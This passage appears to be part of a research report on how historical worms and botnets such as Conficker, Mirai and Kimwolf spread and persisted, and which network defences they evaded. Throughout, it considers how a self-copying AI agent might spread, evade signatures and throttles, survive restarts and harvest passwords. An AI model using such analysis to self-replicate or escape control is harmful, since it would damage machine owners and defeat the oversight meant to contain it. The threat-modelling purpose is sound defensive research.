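A reasoning agent might notice some of these mistakes and repair them without its author's help. One experimental worm driven by a language model has repaired its own failed copies. Whether an agent can notice a fault depends on whether the fault is visible from a single machine. An agent in the Morris worm's position could see a computer slowing down as it ran a dozen copies of the same program. An agent with Code Red's first list of targets might notice that nearly every vulnerable machine it found was already infected.

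Slammer's fault gave no such sign, because a copy confined to scanning a quarter of the internet still found plenty of victims. WannaCry's fault would have been even harder to detect. A copy that got an answer from the domain received the same response it would have received in a researcher's test environment, where its creators wanted it to quit. Better reasoning wouldn't have let it tell a test environment from the real internet.

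An agent also makes errors that a fixed program doesn't. A language model can misread a result, record a failed infection as a success, or make a change that breaks something else. If copies rewrite themselves separately, they may stop recognising one another and infect the same machines repeatedly, as the Morris worm did. A scripted worm repeats the same mistake everywhere, so one discovery such as Hutchins's can stop every copy that has it. If an agent's mistakes differ from copy to copy, each one would stop fewer copies, and defenders would have a harder time finding a single remedy.

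Deliberate limits would also be less reliable in reasoning agents. Code Red II's end date worked because the program could not reinterpret or change it. An agent told to stop on a certain date might misread the instruction or omit it while rewriting its own code.

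## How did Conficker and other updatable worms last for years?

A worm can outlast a single patch if it has several routes of infection, because a machine closed to one route may be open to another. It can also last longer if its author can send new code to the copies already running. Conficker, which appeared in November 2008, had both features. Its author last updated it in April 2009, yet nearly a million machines were still infected more than five years later.

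### Nimda's five routes

Nimda appeared in September 2001, two months after Code Red. Staniford and colleagues count five ways it spread. It attacked Microsoft web servers over the network, mailed itself to addresses it found on infected machines, copied itself into open shared folders, and added code to the pages of infected web servers to attack visitors' browsers. It also searched for back doors (hidden ways in) that Code Red II and another worm had left behind.

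Nimda's routes of infection reinforced one another. Many firewalls blocked connections from outside but let email through, and one employee's infected computer could then reach servers and folders that the firewall hid from the internet. Staniford and colleagues report that Nimda spread widely behind firewalls and persisted for months. Patching the web server did not secure an open folder or remove a back door that Code Red II had installed before the patch.

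### How Conficker got in

Conficker's first version, A, spread only through a flaw in Windows file sharing that let an outsider run a program on the machine. Microsoft had released a patch four weeks before the worm appeared. In January 2009 the security firm Qualys estimated that 30 percent of Windows computers still lacked it, according to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history that the US Department of Homeland Security commissioned. On the worm's first night, the number of machines per hour trying to break into one set of monitored addresses rose from about 3,000, mostly carrying older malware, to 115,000 in 15 hours. The worm was therefore doubling at least every three hours, which is still much slower than Code Red.

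Version B appeared on 29 December with two more ways to spread. It tried a fixed list of simple passwords, such as "123456", on shared folders. It also copied itself to USB drives and abused Autorun, the Windows feature that can start a program when somebody plugs in a drive. The drives carried it to machines it could not have reached over the network, including some in the US government. They also reinfected computers when people saved their files to a drive, cleaned the computer and then plugged the drive back in.

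Sources disagree about how much the new routes added. Batchelder, Bawany and colleagues (2012), in *Microsoft Security Intelligence Report*, write that Conficker A did not spread very successfully because so many machines had the patch, and that B did better because of its extra routes. But the research institute SRI International counted 4.7 million addresses affected by A and 6.7 million by B. These running totals overstate the number of machines, and A had a five-week head start, but A clearly spread widely.

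The extra routes mattered more as the patch spread. Batchelder and colleagues analysed three weeks of reports that Microsoft's security software collected after February 2011. Passwords or a logged-in user's access rights accounted for 60 percent of incidents, the old flaw for 20 percent and Autorun for 6 percent. In most of the rest, the worm was on the machine before the security software was installed. Among organisations alone, weak or stolen passwords accounted for 92 percent (Microsoft, 2012). On home computers running Windows XP, however, the flaw was still slightly more common than passwords. All these figures come from machines with Microsoft's security software, so they leave out machines with no protection, and they include attacks that the software blocked.

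### 250 domain names a day

Each copy of Conficker calculated a new list of 250 domain names every day and tried to contact them for updates. The worm's author could calculate the same list in advance and needed to register only one of the names, while defenders had to control all 250 every day to cut the author off.

Researchers soon worked out the calculation too, and some began registering the domains one by one at their own expense. In February 2009 Microsoft, antivirus companies, academics and domain registries formed the Conficker Working Group to do this systematically. ICANN, the body that coordinates the internet's domain names, waived its fees. Cost was a concern because a few months earlier the company FireEye had tried the same tactic against a spam botnet called Srizbi. FireEye could not afford to continue after about two weeks, and the criminals regained control.

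Conficker's domains only supplied updates, unlike the domain that stopped WannaCry. The Working Group could therefore cut the author off from the worm's copies, but the worm kept spreading. The group also couldn't use the domains to order the copies to delete themselves, because Conficker used encryption to reject instructions from anyone but its author.

The sequence of Conficker versions shows that its author responded to each defence. The version names here are the Conficker Working Group's; Microsoft calls B++ "C" and calls C "D".

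| Version | First seen | Ways of infecting new machines | Ways of receiving updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21 November 2008 | Windows flaw | 250 domains a day |
| B | 29 December 2008 | Windows flaw, weak passwords, USB drives | 250 domains a day, or another infected machine |
| B++ | February 2009 | as B | as B, plus a way that needed no fixed domain |
| C | around the start of March 2009 | none | 500 out of 50,000 domains a day, or other copies of C |
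| E | 7 April 2009 | Windows flaw | other infected machines; deleted itself on 3 May |

The Working Group missed one domain on 10 March 2009 and another on 17 March, and in total nearly a million machines moved to version C. From 1 April, C chose from 50,000 names a day in more than 100 countries' domains, and the group persuaded most of the national registries to block them. The longer list also made a missed domain less useful to the author. Every copy of B tried all 250 names, so one missed domain could reach every copy that was online that day. Each copy of C tried only 500 of the 50,000, so one would have reached about one copy in a hundred.

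Copies of C could also pass updates directly to one another, which blocking domains could not prevent. Version E arrived this way. It installed a program for sending spam and another that sold fake antivirus software. After that the author released nothing more, and the Working Group never learned why.

### How quickly it declined

Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, tracked Conficker infections from February 2009 to September 2014 using logs from the Working Group's sinkholes. Because the worm's author had given up on it, the infection counts mainly reflect how fast people cleaned their machines.

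Counting addresses overstated infections here too. The sinkholes recorded 12 million addresses in six weeks of late 2014, when fewer than a million machines were infected. The size of the error also varied by country. A customer in the Netherlands could keep an address for months, while in Germany it typically changed every day, so a weekly count would have made Germany look much worse. Asghari and colleagues therefore counted the addresses seen in an average hour. That misses machines that are switched off or silent at the time, but it is a fair basis for comparing rates of decline.

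In most of the 62 countries they studied, infections peaked around the end of 2010 and then fell by a roughly constant percentage. If H is the number infected at the peak, t_p the time of the peak and δ the rate of decline, then

I(t) = H e^(−δ(t − t_p))

The median δ was 0.009 per week. At that rate, the number of infected machines falls 37 percent a year and halves every year and a half. The decline was about 23 percent a year in the slowest countries and more than 50 percent in the fastest. δ is the removal rate minus the rate at which each infected machine still infects others, or δ = γ − K S/N in the notation of the epidemic model.

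The sinkhole is a better guide to the number of infected computers than Microsoft's detections, which seemed to show the opposite trend. Those detections had more than tripled since early 2009 and reached 1.7 million computers in the last quarter of 2011, but they include attacks that the software blocked, and they also grow when more people install the software.

### What sped up the cleanup

Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, had national programmes in which internet providers told customers their machines were infected and helped clean them. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that Conficker infections fell faster in those countries. Only a handful of countries had such programmes, so the comparison could have missed a modest effect. Participants in Germany and the Netherlands said providers received the Conficker data, and some providers may have ignored it because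 the worm no longer seemed dangerous. Two North American providers that warned customers said some ignored repeated notices and others were soon reinfected.

A country's level of computing development and its share of pirated software together explained 78 percent of the variation in peak infection levels, after adjusting for how many people used Windows XP and Vista. Countries with a lot of piracy had peaks about 5.5 times as high as countries with little. People with pirated copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates for fear that an update will disable the copy. This explains how many machines caught Conficker, but not how fast owners removed it.

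The researchers found only a weak link between the speed of cleanup and how quickly people replaced Windows XP and Vista. In many countries Conficker declined more slowly than those systems did, so the researchers conclude that its victims were less likely than others to upgrade. That is plausible, but new infections would also have slowed the decline, even if victims replaced their computers as often as everyone else.

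### The latest counts

In 2011 SecurityWeek reported that four million IP addresses a day were contacting Conficker's update servers, which it took to mean about two million infected computers. Around 2015 DomainTools put the number of infected addresses at over 700,000. Graham Cluley's *Seven years on, the Conficker worm is not dead… but dominating* cites a Working Group estimate of over 600,000 from about the end of 2015, which appears to be the last worldwide count.

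If the number of infections had kept falling by 37 percent a year, only about 3,500 would be left in late 2026. But the decline may have slowed. The security company Trend Micro detected Conficker about 288,000 times among its customers in 2014, 298,000 times in 2015, and more than 20,000 times a month in 2016 and 2017. This is weak evidence, because Trend Micro's count fell by 84 percent between 2013 and 2014, far faster than the number of infections can have fallen.

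Sinkholes also miss machines that cannot reach the internet, and some of the longest-lived infections are probably on such machines. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) concerns a Conficker infection at the Gundremmingen nuclear power plant in Germany in 2016. Carhart and Hoff (2026) report in *Practical Considerations for Legacy Commodity Malware Cleanup in OT* that industrial companies installing detection tools for the first time are finding malware that has been there for years, sometimes decades. Carhart (2026) writes in *We Wrote an Academic Paper on Conficker in 2026* that 10 to 70 different worms in one network is not unusual. The computers are too old to run modern security software, and they are hard to take out of service because production depends on them.

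### Adaptable worm or neglected machines?

The updates contributed little to Conficker's long life. The number of infected machines kept growing for more than a year and a half after the last update. Version C had the best update channels but could not infect new machines, and it fell from over a million addresses to between 300,000 and 400,000 between April and December 2009. Over the same period, A and B, which could still spread, levelled off at about six million. Some of C's decline may reflect gaps in the sinkhole data, since its list of domains was so long, but the difference between the versions is large.

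C lost 60 to 70 percent of its infected computers in eight months, which also implies that an infection lasted roughly 200 to 270 days on average. In May 2009 the security company Symantec estimated that there were 50,000 infections a day, some of them reinfections. With between five and thirteen million infected computers and new infections roughly balancing cleanups, the average infection would have lasted a similar 100 to 260 days. So most victims did eventually remove the worm, and it survived by infecting new computers or reinfecting cleaned ones.

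Conficker did not have to find new machines quickly. If machines infected with variants A and B lost the worm at the same rate as those with C, a net decline of 37 percent a year means that each infected machine was still infecting about one other per year. This estimate combines data from different years, so it is only accurate to an order of magnitude. Even an AI agent that needed days to copy itself could match that pace, provided it could run on such machines and find weaknesses in them.

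The extra routes of infection helped Conficker, especially inside organisations that had installed the patch, but a worm could last for years without them. Version A only ever exploited one flaw, and 42 percent of its incidents in Microsoft's 2011 data were still new attempts to exploit it, more than two years after the patch. Slammer had a single exploit and could not receive updates, and it lasted at least 13 years.

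That leaves neglect as the main cause, though Conficker caused some of it by turning off Windows updates and antivirus programs and blocking access to security companies' websites. Machines whose owners had relied on automatic updates stopped receiving them. Other evidence suggests that many victims were poorly protected in general. About 15 percent of the addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a later and more dangerous botnet, also appeared in Conficker's logs. The overlap was 6 percent when Asghari and colleagues compared the addresses day by day.

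A reasoning agent would therefore not need ingenuity to survive for years on unmaintained machines, but ingenuity could help it on maintained ones. Conficker's password list never changed after 2009, so an administrator who chose a better password closed that route permanently. An agent could instead search the machines it had already infected for working passwords, and a stronger password alone would not stop it.

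## Why do Mirai-type botnets keep reinfecting the same devices?

Conficker lasted on computers that nobody maintained. Cameras, video recorders and home routers are often even more neglected, because most owners never log in to them or update them. Mirai, a botnet made of such devices, appeared in August 2016. Its operators used it for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood websites with traffic. On 21 October they attacked Dyn, a company that handled domain names for other firms, and made Amazon, Netflix and Twitter hard to reach. Mirai's author had published the source code three weeks earlier, and other people have built botnets from it ever since.

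Mirai spread when infected devices tried to log in to others using a list of 62 factory-set username and password pairs. They reported each working pair to a server, and a separate program run by the attacker installed Mirai on the new device. Once running, Mirai deleted its own file and stayed only in memory, so a restart removed it. But the restart did not change the password, so the next infected device to probe that address could log in the same way.

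### How Mirai grew

*Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) tracked the botnet for seven months by monitoring 4.7 million IP addresses for its probes. Every Mirai probe had a feature that distinguished it from other scanning. The researchers estimated the botnet's size from the number of devices probing at the start of each hour.

Mirai's reported doubling time of 75 minutes seems to be an average over its first 20 hours, when it reached 64,500 devices. A worm that started from one machine and doubled every 75 minutes would reach about that number in 20 hours. Mirai instead had 834 devices probing within a minute and 11,000 infected within ten minutes, then grew less than sixfold over the rest of the 20 hours. The first burst probably consisted of devices that a server had found in a two-hour scan shortly beforehand.

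Mirai levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000 devices in September 2016. It peaked at 600,000 in late November, after a new variant began exploiting a flaw in the remote management of home routers, and fell to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017.

### A model with reinfection

The model of reboots during Code Red also fits Mirai. Epidemiologists call it the SIS model, because each device goes from susceptible to infected and back to susceptible. With S for the devices that are clean but still vulnerable, it is

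dS/dt = γ I − K I S/N

dI/dt = K I S/N − γ I

As with Code Red, the number of infected devices settles at N (1 − γ/K) if K is larger than γ. If K is smaller, the botnet dies out. The worm never runs out of devices to infect, because every device that restarts can be infected again.

Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, tested this cycle by infecting seven household and office devices with Mirai. Restarting the devices removed the infection from all seven. Once reconnected to the internet, six caught it again within an hour on average, and the router in under two minutes. The seventh, a camera, stayed clean for 48 hours because it refused all logins for 30 minutes after a failed one, and frequent attacks kept it locked.

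The average for the six was 21 minutes. A device that restarted once a day and caught Mirai again 21 minutes after each restart would be infected more than 98 percent of the time.

In reality some cleanups are permanent, and shops keep selling new vulnerable devices. Let b be the number of new vulnerable devices per day and p the share of cleanups that are permanent. The first equation becomes

dS/dt = b + (1 − p) γ I − K I S/N

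with K/N fixed at its starting value, and the number of infected devices now settles at

I = b / (p γ)

If people connect 1,000 new vulnerable devices a day, an infection lasts five days on average, and one cleanup in ten is permanent, the botnet settles at 50,000 devices. If one cleanup in five were permanent, it would settle at 25,000. This size does not depend on K, so a worm that spreads twice as fast ends up no larger, provided it can sustain itself. The estimate is slightly too simple because it ignores vulnerable devices that owners throw away before the worm reaches them. A faster worm would infect more of these.

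### Cleanup in real homes

Çetin and colleagues also worked with a European internet provider with several million customers. From November 2017 they randomly assigned customers with Mirai infections to three groups. The provider quarantined one group, blocking all but 41 websites and showing a page that explained how to clean up. It emailed the same advice to the second group and told the third group nothing for 14 days. For comparison, the researchers followed customers whom the provider had quarantined earlier that year with an older message, and customers of two other networks that sent no warnings.

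| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No warning | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| Quarantine, older message | 97 | 88% | 27 hours |
| Cheaper brand, no warning | 61 | 74% | 51 hours |
| Business customers, no warning | 62 | 58% | 198 hours |

The groups were small, but the difference between quarantine and no warning was statistically significant (p = 0.036). Email made no measurable difference. In the group that received no warning, 37 percent of infections disappeared from the monitoring data within an hour, probably because people switched devices off. Infections lasted longer among business customers, probably because they restart their equipment less often.

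Surprisingly few customers caught Mirai again. Of the 97 in the earlier quarantine, only five reappeared in the data during the next five months, although the laboratory test suggests that an unprotected device would have been reinfected in less than an hour. Some customers had done more than restart a device. About 40 percent of those in quarantine mentioned disconnecting one, and resetting a router can close the openings that Mirai used. These steps can't explain the results for the group that received no warning, because the researchers counted a customer as clean only if no infection appeared for another three weeks.

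The researchers ruled out changing addresses and stray warnings as explanations for the low number of reinfections, and found no satisfactory one. Other malware, without Mirai's quirk, may have taken over the devices, a possibility they could not exclude. But the total number of Mirai infections in the monitoring data stayed roughly constant, which makes a wholesale takeover less likely. The SIS model therefore describes an exposed device in a laboratory well, but it probably overstates how often the same household device catches Mirai again.

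If an AI agent needed two days to copy itself, a restart would often remove it from devices like these before it had finished one copy. The agent would have to survive restarts or concentrate on devices that people rarely switch off.

### Rival strains

Mirai removed competing malware from each device and closed the ports through which it had entered, so other strains could not infect the device until it restarted. After the release of the source code, Antonakakis and colleagues found 33 separate groups of control servers. The original botnet led at first, but two others had overtaken it by mid-October. Frequent updates did not ensure success. One group that kept adding passwords ranked 19th by traffic to its servers, while the group that attacked Dyn ranked first with code that showed no such updates. Operators also attacked one another, and Mirai attacks targeted 47 of the 484 known control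 servers.

In *Examining mirai's battle over the internet of things* (2020), Doerr and Griffioen used 7,500 honeypots (decoy devices that record attacks) to study the competition between botnets. The honeypots received 300 million infection attempts. Particular strains were closely tied to particular networks, and malware authors adopted their competitors' methods over time. Surprisingly, Mirai and its variants could not sustain themselves and would die out unless operators continually seeded new infections.

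This does not contradict the laboratory test, since a device there could catch any strain, including from an operator's own server. For a single strain, suppose that the operator infects u devices per day directly and that vulnerable devices are plentiful. If K is smaller than γ, the botnet settles at

I = u / (γ − K)

If K is 80 percent of γ, each device the operator infects leads to five infections in total, including its own. The botnet can look stable for years, but it shrinks once the operator stops infecting devices.

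Mozi, another botnet of household devices, seems to be an exception. In late 2023, infected devices received an update meant to dismantle it. More than two years later, *MoZombie* (Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen) found it still spreading with nobody maintaining it. Its devices communicate directly with one another and pass the malware on, whereas Mirai's original design depended on the attacker's servers for every new infection.

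### Kimwolf

Home routers usually block connections from outside, which keeps many vulnerable devices out of a scanning worm's reach. Kimwolf, a botnet that appeared in October 2025, got around this. Its operators started it using an existing botnet called Aisuru.

The Kimwolf botnet spread through residential proxy networks, which let paying customers send traffic through other people's home connections. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2026), a security news site, the software that turns a device into such a relay often comes quietly bundled with mobile apps and games. Kimwolf used these relays to enter home networks and infect other devices there. About two-thirds of its victims were Android TV boxes with no security or login. OODA Loop's *Kimwolf Android Botnet Grows Through Residential Proxy Networks* adds that many were cheap boxes sold with malware already installed.

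Estimates of Kimwolf's size vary. Paganini (2026), in *Kimwolf botnet leverages residential proxies to hijack 2M+ Android devices*, cites estimates of over 1.8 million devices from the Chinese security firm XLab and more than 2 million from the security startup Synthient. Help Net Security's *Suspected KimWolf botnet admin arrested over DDoS-for-hire operation* (2026) gives more than one million. US prosecutors linked Kimwolf to attacks of nearly 30 terabits per second, almost 50 times the size of Mirai's record attack in September 2016. Researchers at Anthropic have estimated how many copies of an AI model a hijacked fleet of about Kimwolf's size could run.

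Synthient published the weakness in the proxy networks on 2 January 2026. KrebsOnSecurity's *Feds Disrupt IoT Botnets Behind Huge DDoS Attacks* (2026) reports that the disclosure slowed Kimwolf somewhat, but several other botnets copied its method and competed for the same devices. On 19 March, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany acted against the servers and domains of Kimwolf, Aisuru and two rivals, JackSkid and Mossad. The four botnets had infected more than three million devices in total. In May, Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old Ottawa man whom prosecutors accuse of running Kimwolf, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Alleged Kimwolf Botmaster ‘Dort’ Arrested, Charged in U.S. and Canada* (2026).

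### What shrinks the pool

Updates work quickly when one company controls the devices. In November 2016, a Mirai variant that infected routers briefly put several European networks among the ten with the most infections, but they had dropped out of that group by 10 December. Antonakakis and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to Deutsche Telekom, which could update its customers' routers remotely. Cameras and recorders, by contrast, come from dozens of makers. Many don't update automatically, and makers often end support while people are still using the devices. If a TV box comes with malware installed, a factory reset may not remove it.

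Replacing an old device reduces the number of vulnerable devices only if the new one is more secure. Disconnecting a device works immediately, and quarantine seems to prompt people to do this, since only 7.5 percent of customers who received just an email mentioned disconnecting a device.

Internet providers can act without waiting for device makers or owners. Between September 2016 and February 2017, Mirai lost 98.5 percent of its devices on Telefónica's Colombian network. That network and two others accounted for 30 percent of the total decline, which suggests that their operators stepped in, though Antonakakis and colleagues had no direct evidence. Çetin and colleagues traced over 87 percent of Mirai's infected addresses to consumer broadband networks, so providers could reach most of the victims. But providers have little reason to pay for this. About half of the quarantined customers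 called the help desk, and in the group with the older message, 18 of 97 said they could not work and five threatened to cancel their contracts.

Closing the proxy route protects home devices without changing the devices themselves. IPIDEA, a proxy company whose network Kimwolf had used heavily, issued a patch to close exposed ports. Poireault (2026), in *FBI, Google Take Down NetNut Proxy Network Used by Cyber Threat Actors*, reports the July takedown of another proxy network, which had infected devices with Mirai variants.

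Arrests and server seizures leave the devices as vulnerable as before. These measures can shrink a botnet that needs its operator to keep seeding infections, as the 2020 study found for Mirai's variants, but only until another operator takes over the devices. That takes little skill because Mirai's source code is public. Arrests and seizures would do little against a botnet like Mozi, which spreads without an operator.

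Rules on default passwords act on b, the supply of new vulnerable devices, so they take years to have much effect. Britain has banned shared default passwords on new consumer devices since April 2024. Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs* describes a 2020 US law that sets security standards only for devices the government buys. A ban on default passwords alone would not have protected most of the devices Kimwolf infected, because they had no password.

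## What did slow or selective worms gain, and which defences miss them?

Code Red, Slammer and Mirai all probed random addresses at high speed, and most defences that researchers designed after 2001 look for that behaviour. A worm can show less of it by probing slowly, or by attacking only machines that its victims already communicate with. Slow probing alone can evade defences that count probes per second, but not those that count probes in total.

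### Network telescopes

Researchers measured Code Red and Mirai with network telescopes, which are blocks of unused addresses. Nobody has a reason to contact an unused address, so any traffic that arrives is suspicious. The largest telescope that recorded Code Red covered 1/256 of the address space.

The number of probes a worm needs does not depend on its speed. After all its copies together have sent P probes to random addresses, the chance that none has hit a particular machine is about e^(−P/2^32). The infected share of the pool is therefore

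I/N = 1 − e^(−P/2^32)

Infecting half the pool takes about 3 billion probes, however large the pool is, and a telescope of that size receives about 11.6 million of them. The worm needs more probes if owners clean infected machines while it spreads.

If Code Red had probed a thousand times more slowly, the number of infected machines would have doubled every 16 days, and the worm would have needed about ten months to infect half its pool. The telescope would still have received the same 11.6 million probes, nine-tenths of them in the last two months. But the early probes would have been hard to distinguish from those of older malware, unless they had something recognisable in common.

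The slower worm would also have been much easier to get rid of. Each infected machine would have needed about 23 days to find one victim, compared with 33 minutes for the real Code Red, so the outbreak would have died out if owners had cleaned and patched infected machines within three weeks on average.

A worm that contacts only machines its victims already know sends nothing to a telescope, however fast it spreads.

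### Limits on new connections

Williamson (2002), in *Throttling Viruses*, observed that an infected machine connects to as many different machines as it can, as fast as it can, while an uninfected one makes new contacts more slowly and often returns to machines it has used recently. He proposed a throttle that limits how fast a machine can connect to new ones. Twycross and Williamson (2003), in *Implementing and Testing a Virus Throttle*, tested it on a real worm, a version of Nimda, and the throttle stopped the spread in less than a second.

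The throttle has no effect on a worm that already makes new connections as slowly as a normal computer. Even against fast worms, Moore and colleagues expected it to slow them by a factor of ten at most if every machine used it, and infections would still grow exponentially.

A worm that spreads through known contacts can still trigger a throttle if it tries them all at once. Williamson later considered worms that spread through instant-messaging contact lists. The longer a user's list, the more likely such a worm is to trigger the throttle. He concluded that throttling can't stop such a worm but slows it, whatever the pattern of contacts between users, giving people time to prepare a more definite remedy.

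### Failed connections

A program that guesses addresses mostly finds nothing there. Jung, Paxson and colleagues (2004), in *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, built a detector on this fact. Each time an outside machine contacts a new address at the monitored site, the detector notes whether the connection succeeded and updates a ratio:

Λ = product over all first contacts of Pr(outcome | scanner) / Pr(outcome | ordinary visitor)

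A failed connection raises Λ because it is more likely to come from a scanner, and a successful one lowers it. The detector reports a scanner when Λ passes an upper limit, treats the machine as harmless when Λ falls below a lower limit, and otherwise waits for more contacts. The formula does not include the time between contacts.

Jung and colleagues tested the method on a day of connection records from each of two research laboratories. At the larger one it caught 96 percent of the known and suspected scanners, while two widely used detection programs, Bro and Snort, caught 15 and 13 percent. The comparison favours the new method because the researchers identified the suspected scanners partly by their high share of failed connections, and they admit that this makes their argument nearly circular.

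The method could not classify 11 of the 83 machines known to carry web worms at the two sites, because these slow worms had contacted too few addresses by the end of the day. With a longer record, it would probably have caught more of them. But keeping records of every outside machine for weeks takes a lot of memory, and the larger laboratory already had more scanners than it could block.

Jung, Milito and Paxson (2008), in *On the adaptive real-time detection of fast-propagating network worms*, developed another test, based on how fast a machine contacts new destinations. As the title suggests, it is meant for worms that spread quickly. Alsaleh and van Oorschot (2011), in *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, still considered the older type of test effective, but noted that machines and services on many networks by then came and went, which makes detection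 harder because innocent connections can fail.

An infected machine that contacts only machines it already deals with makes few failed connections for a defence to count. Weaver, Staniford and Paxson (2004) note in *Very Fast Containment of Scanning Worms* that several types of worm do not scan at all, and call containing them an open research problem.

### Signatures and reaction times

Signature systems inspect the content of traffic. Some generate signatures automatically by searching for the same string of bytes passing between many machines. A slow worm gives them fewer copies to compare, so they take longer to detect it. But once someone has a sample, a signature made from it works at any spreading speed and along any route, as long as the filter can read the traffic.

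Moore and colleagues compared content filtering with blocking the addresses of infected machines one by one. They simulated a worm that could infect 360,000 machines and sent 10 probes per second, and assumed that the whole internet took part in the defence. To keep infections to 1 percent of those machines after a day, defenders had to block each infected machine within 20 minutes of infection. With content filtering, they had two hours from the start of the outbreak, because one signature stops every copy.

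That advantage depends on the copies being alike. If each copy looked different, defenders could need a separate signature for every infected machine, and filtering would be no better than blocking addresses. A reasoning agent that devises a new attack for each target comes closer to this than any scripted worm, although defenders could still base a signature on any program files it carries unchanged.

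The 20 minutes match the average time an infected machine takes to find its first victim. With 360,000 vulnerable machines, a random probe finds one about once in 11,900 tries, which takes 20 minutes at 10 probes per second. Defenders therefore have to block an infected machine within that time, on average. A worm a hundred times slower would give them about 33 hours.

The extra time helps only if somebody notices the worm, and Moore and colleagues warned that a stealthy enough worm might evade most practical methods of detecting an outbreak. In their simulations, worms also spread through gaps in coverage. Even when the 100 best-connected networks filtered all the traffic passing through them, a worm sending 100 probes per second reached at least 18 percent of its pool of vulnerable machines through the remaining paths, however quickly the filters reacted.

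### Capping the total number of addresses

*Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms* (Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi, 2005) proposes limiting how many different addresses a machine may contact over several weeks, regardless of speed. A machine that reaches the limit must go offline for a thorough check before it can return. Every other machine gets the same check at the end of the period, and then all counts restart from zero.

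Let M be the limit and p = N/2^32 the chance that a random probe finds a vulnerable machine. An infected machine can then infect M p others on average before it has to stop. Sellke and colleagues treat the early outbreak as a branching process, in which each infected machine independently produces a random number of new ones. Such a process is certain to die out only if that average is at most one, so the condition is

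M ≤ 2^32/N

The limit is about 11,900 addresses for Code Red's pool of 360,000 and about 35,800 for Slammer, with an assumed pool of 120,000. The limit does not depend on probing speed, because a worm that probes half as fast takes twice as long to reach it and finds the same number of victims on the way.

If the outbreak starts with I₀ infected machines and M p is below one, the average total number infected is I₀/(1 − M p). The table applies this formula to Code Red, starting from ten machines. Sellke and colleagues calculated the last column and confirmed the result for 10,000 addresses by simulating 1,000 outbreaks.

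| Addresses allowed per machine | Victims per infected machine | Average total infected | Total infected in 95% of outbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.42 | 17 | at most 27 |
| 7,500 | 0.63 | 27 | at most 50 |
| 10,000 | 0.84 | 62 | at most 150 |

To see whether such a limit would disturb normal users, the researchers examined a month of connections from 1,645 machines at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. In that month, 97 percent of the machines contacted fewer than 100 different addresses, and the busiest contacted about 4,000. But the record dates from 1993, when few people used the web. A computer today contacts far more addresses in a month, so the limit would stop more uninfected machines.

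Sellke and colleagues acknowledge that the method may need universal adoption to work best. It also relies on the check, because a machine that passes while still infected gets a new allowance. The limit has to be lower when more machines are vulnerable. With 10 million vulnerable machines, it would be about 430 addresses, which many ordinary computers would exceed.

A worm that selects its targets can spread despite the cap because the formula assumes random addresses. If a share q of its targets is vulnerable, the limit has to be 1/q. For a worm that finds one vulnerable machine in every ten it tries, that is ten addresses, too few for normal use of a computer.

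Weaver and colleagues suggest scattering an organisation's machines over a larger range of private addresses to make them harder to find. If 65,000 workstations were spread at random over 16.8 million addresses, about one probe in 256 would find one. This hinders a worm that guesses addresses, but not one that reads them from the machines it has infected.

### Contagion worms

In 2002, Staniford and colleagues described a "contagion worm" that does not search for targets. An infected web server infects the browsers of people who visit it, and those browsers infect the next servers they visit. The worm spreads over connections that people make anyway, so the traffic shows no burst of new contacts and no unusual connection failures. The researchers estimated that such a worm could infect more than 10 million machines.

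Their best example was file-sharing software, in which each computer both requests and supplies files, so a worm could spread with a single exploit. In November 2001, 5,800 computers at one university used such software to exchange files with 9 million different outside addresses. As with Code Red and Conficker, the number of addresses is not the number of machines. Using this figure to estimate how far a worm could spread also assumes that nearly everyone ran the same vulnerable program.

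A contagion worm can spread only as fast as its victims happen to connect to one another. It can't reach people who don't use the vulnerable software, and the web version needs two exploits, one for servers and one for browsers. Staniford and colleagues expected it to spread much more slowly than a scanning worm, but lacked the data to calculate by how much.

They also thought the worm could be detected. It still has to send a copy of itself, so a monitor that can interpret requests to the particular software could recognise an abnormal one. A program that checks files for changes on the victim's computer might also reveal it.

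### Self-stopping worms

Most worms keep probing after they have infected nearly every machine they can, and the probes reveal which machines are infected. Owners and internet providers learned about many Code Red and Mirai infections this way. *Self-Stopping Worms* (Ma, Voelker and Savage, 2005) studied a worm whose copies stop probing once most of the vulnerable machines are infected. It found that the copies could do this without communicating with one another, because each can estimate from its own probes how many vulnerable machines are still uninfected.

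A worm that stops probing early is as visible as any other while it spreads. Once it stops, defenders who have not recorded its probes no longer have an easy way to list the infected machines. But stopping early leaves some machines uninfected. By the formula for random probing, going from 90 to 99 percent of the vulnerable machines takes as many probes as infecting the first 90 percent.

The larger drawback of stopping is that copies that no longer spread do not replace the ones owners remove, so the worm shrinks from the moment it stops. Conficker C shrank this way because it could not infect new machines. A worm that stopped itself and ran only in memory would lose each machine at its next reboot.

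Programmers have also given worms fixed end dates. *Strategies of Computer Worms*, a textbook chapter from 2005, describes Welchia, a worm whose first version removed itself in early 2004. A honeypot recorded the sudden drop in attacks. According to the chapter, many worms with such a feature never stop because the feature has bugs, and other people often alter worms to remove the limit.

### Stuxnet

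Stuxnet is the best-documented worm deliberately built to limit its own spread. It sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium-enrichment plant by interfering with the industrial controllers that ran them. It spread through USB drives, local networks and the project files that engineers use to program Siemens controllers, and it did not probe random internet addresses.

According to Symantec's 2011 analysis, an infected USB drive could normally pass Stuxnet to only three machines. The worm also checked which controllers it had reached and interfered only with those that had a particular arrangement of motor drives. It was programmed to stop spreading on 24 June 2012.

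By late September 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 machines infected with Stuxnet, about 60 percent of them in Iran. Conficker, which exploited one of the same Windows flaws, infected millions. Stuxnet had a single target, but about 40,000 of the machines it infected were outside Iran, so its limits on spreading only partly contained it.

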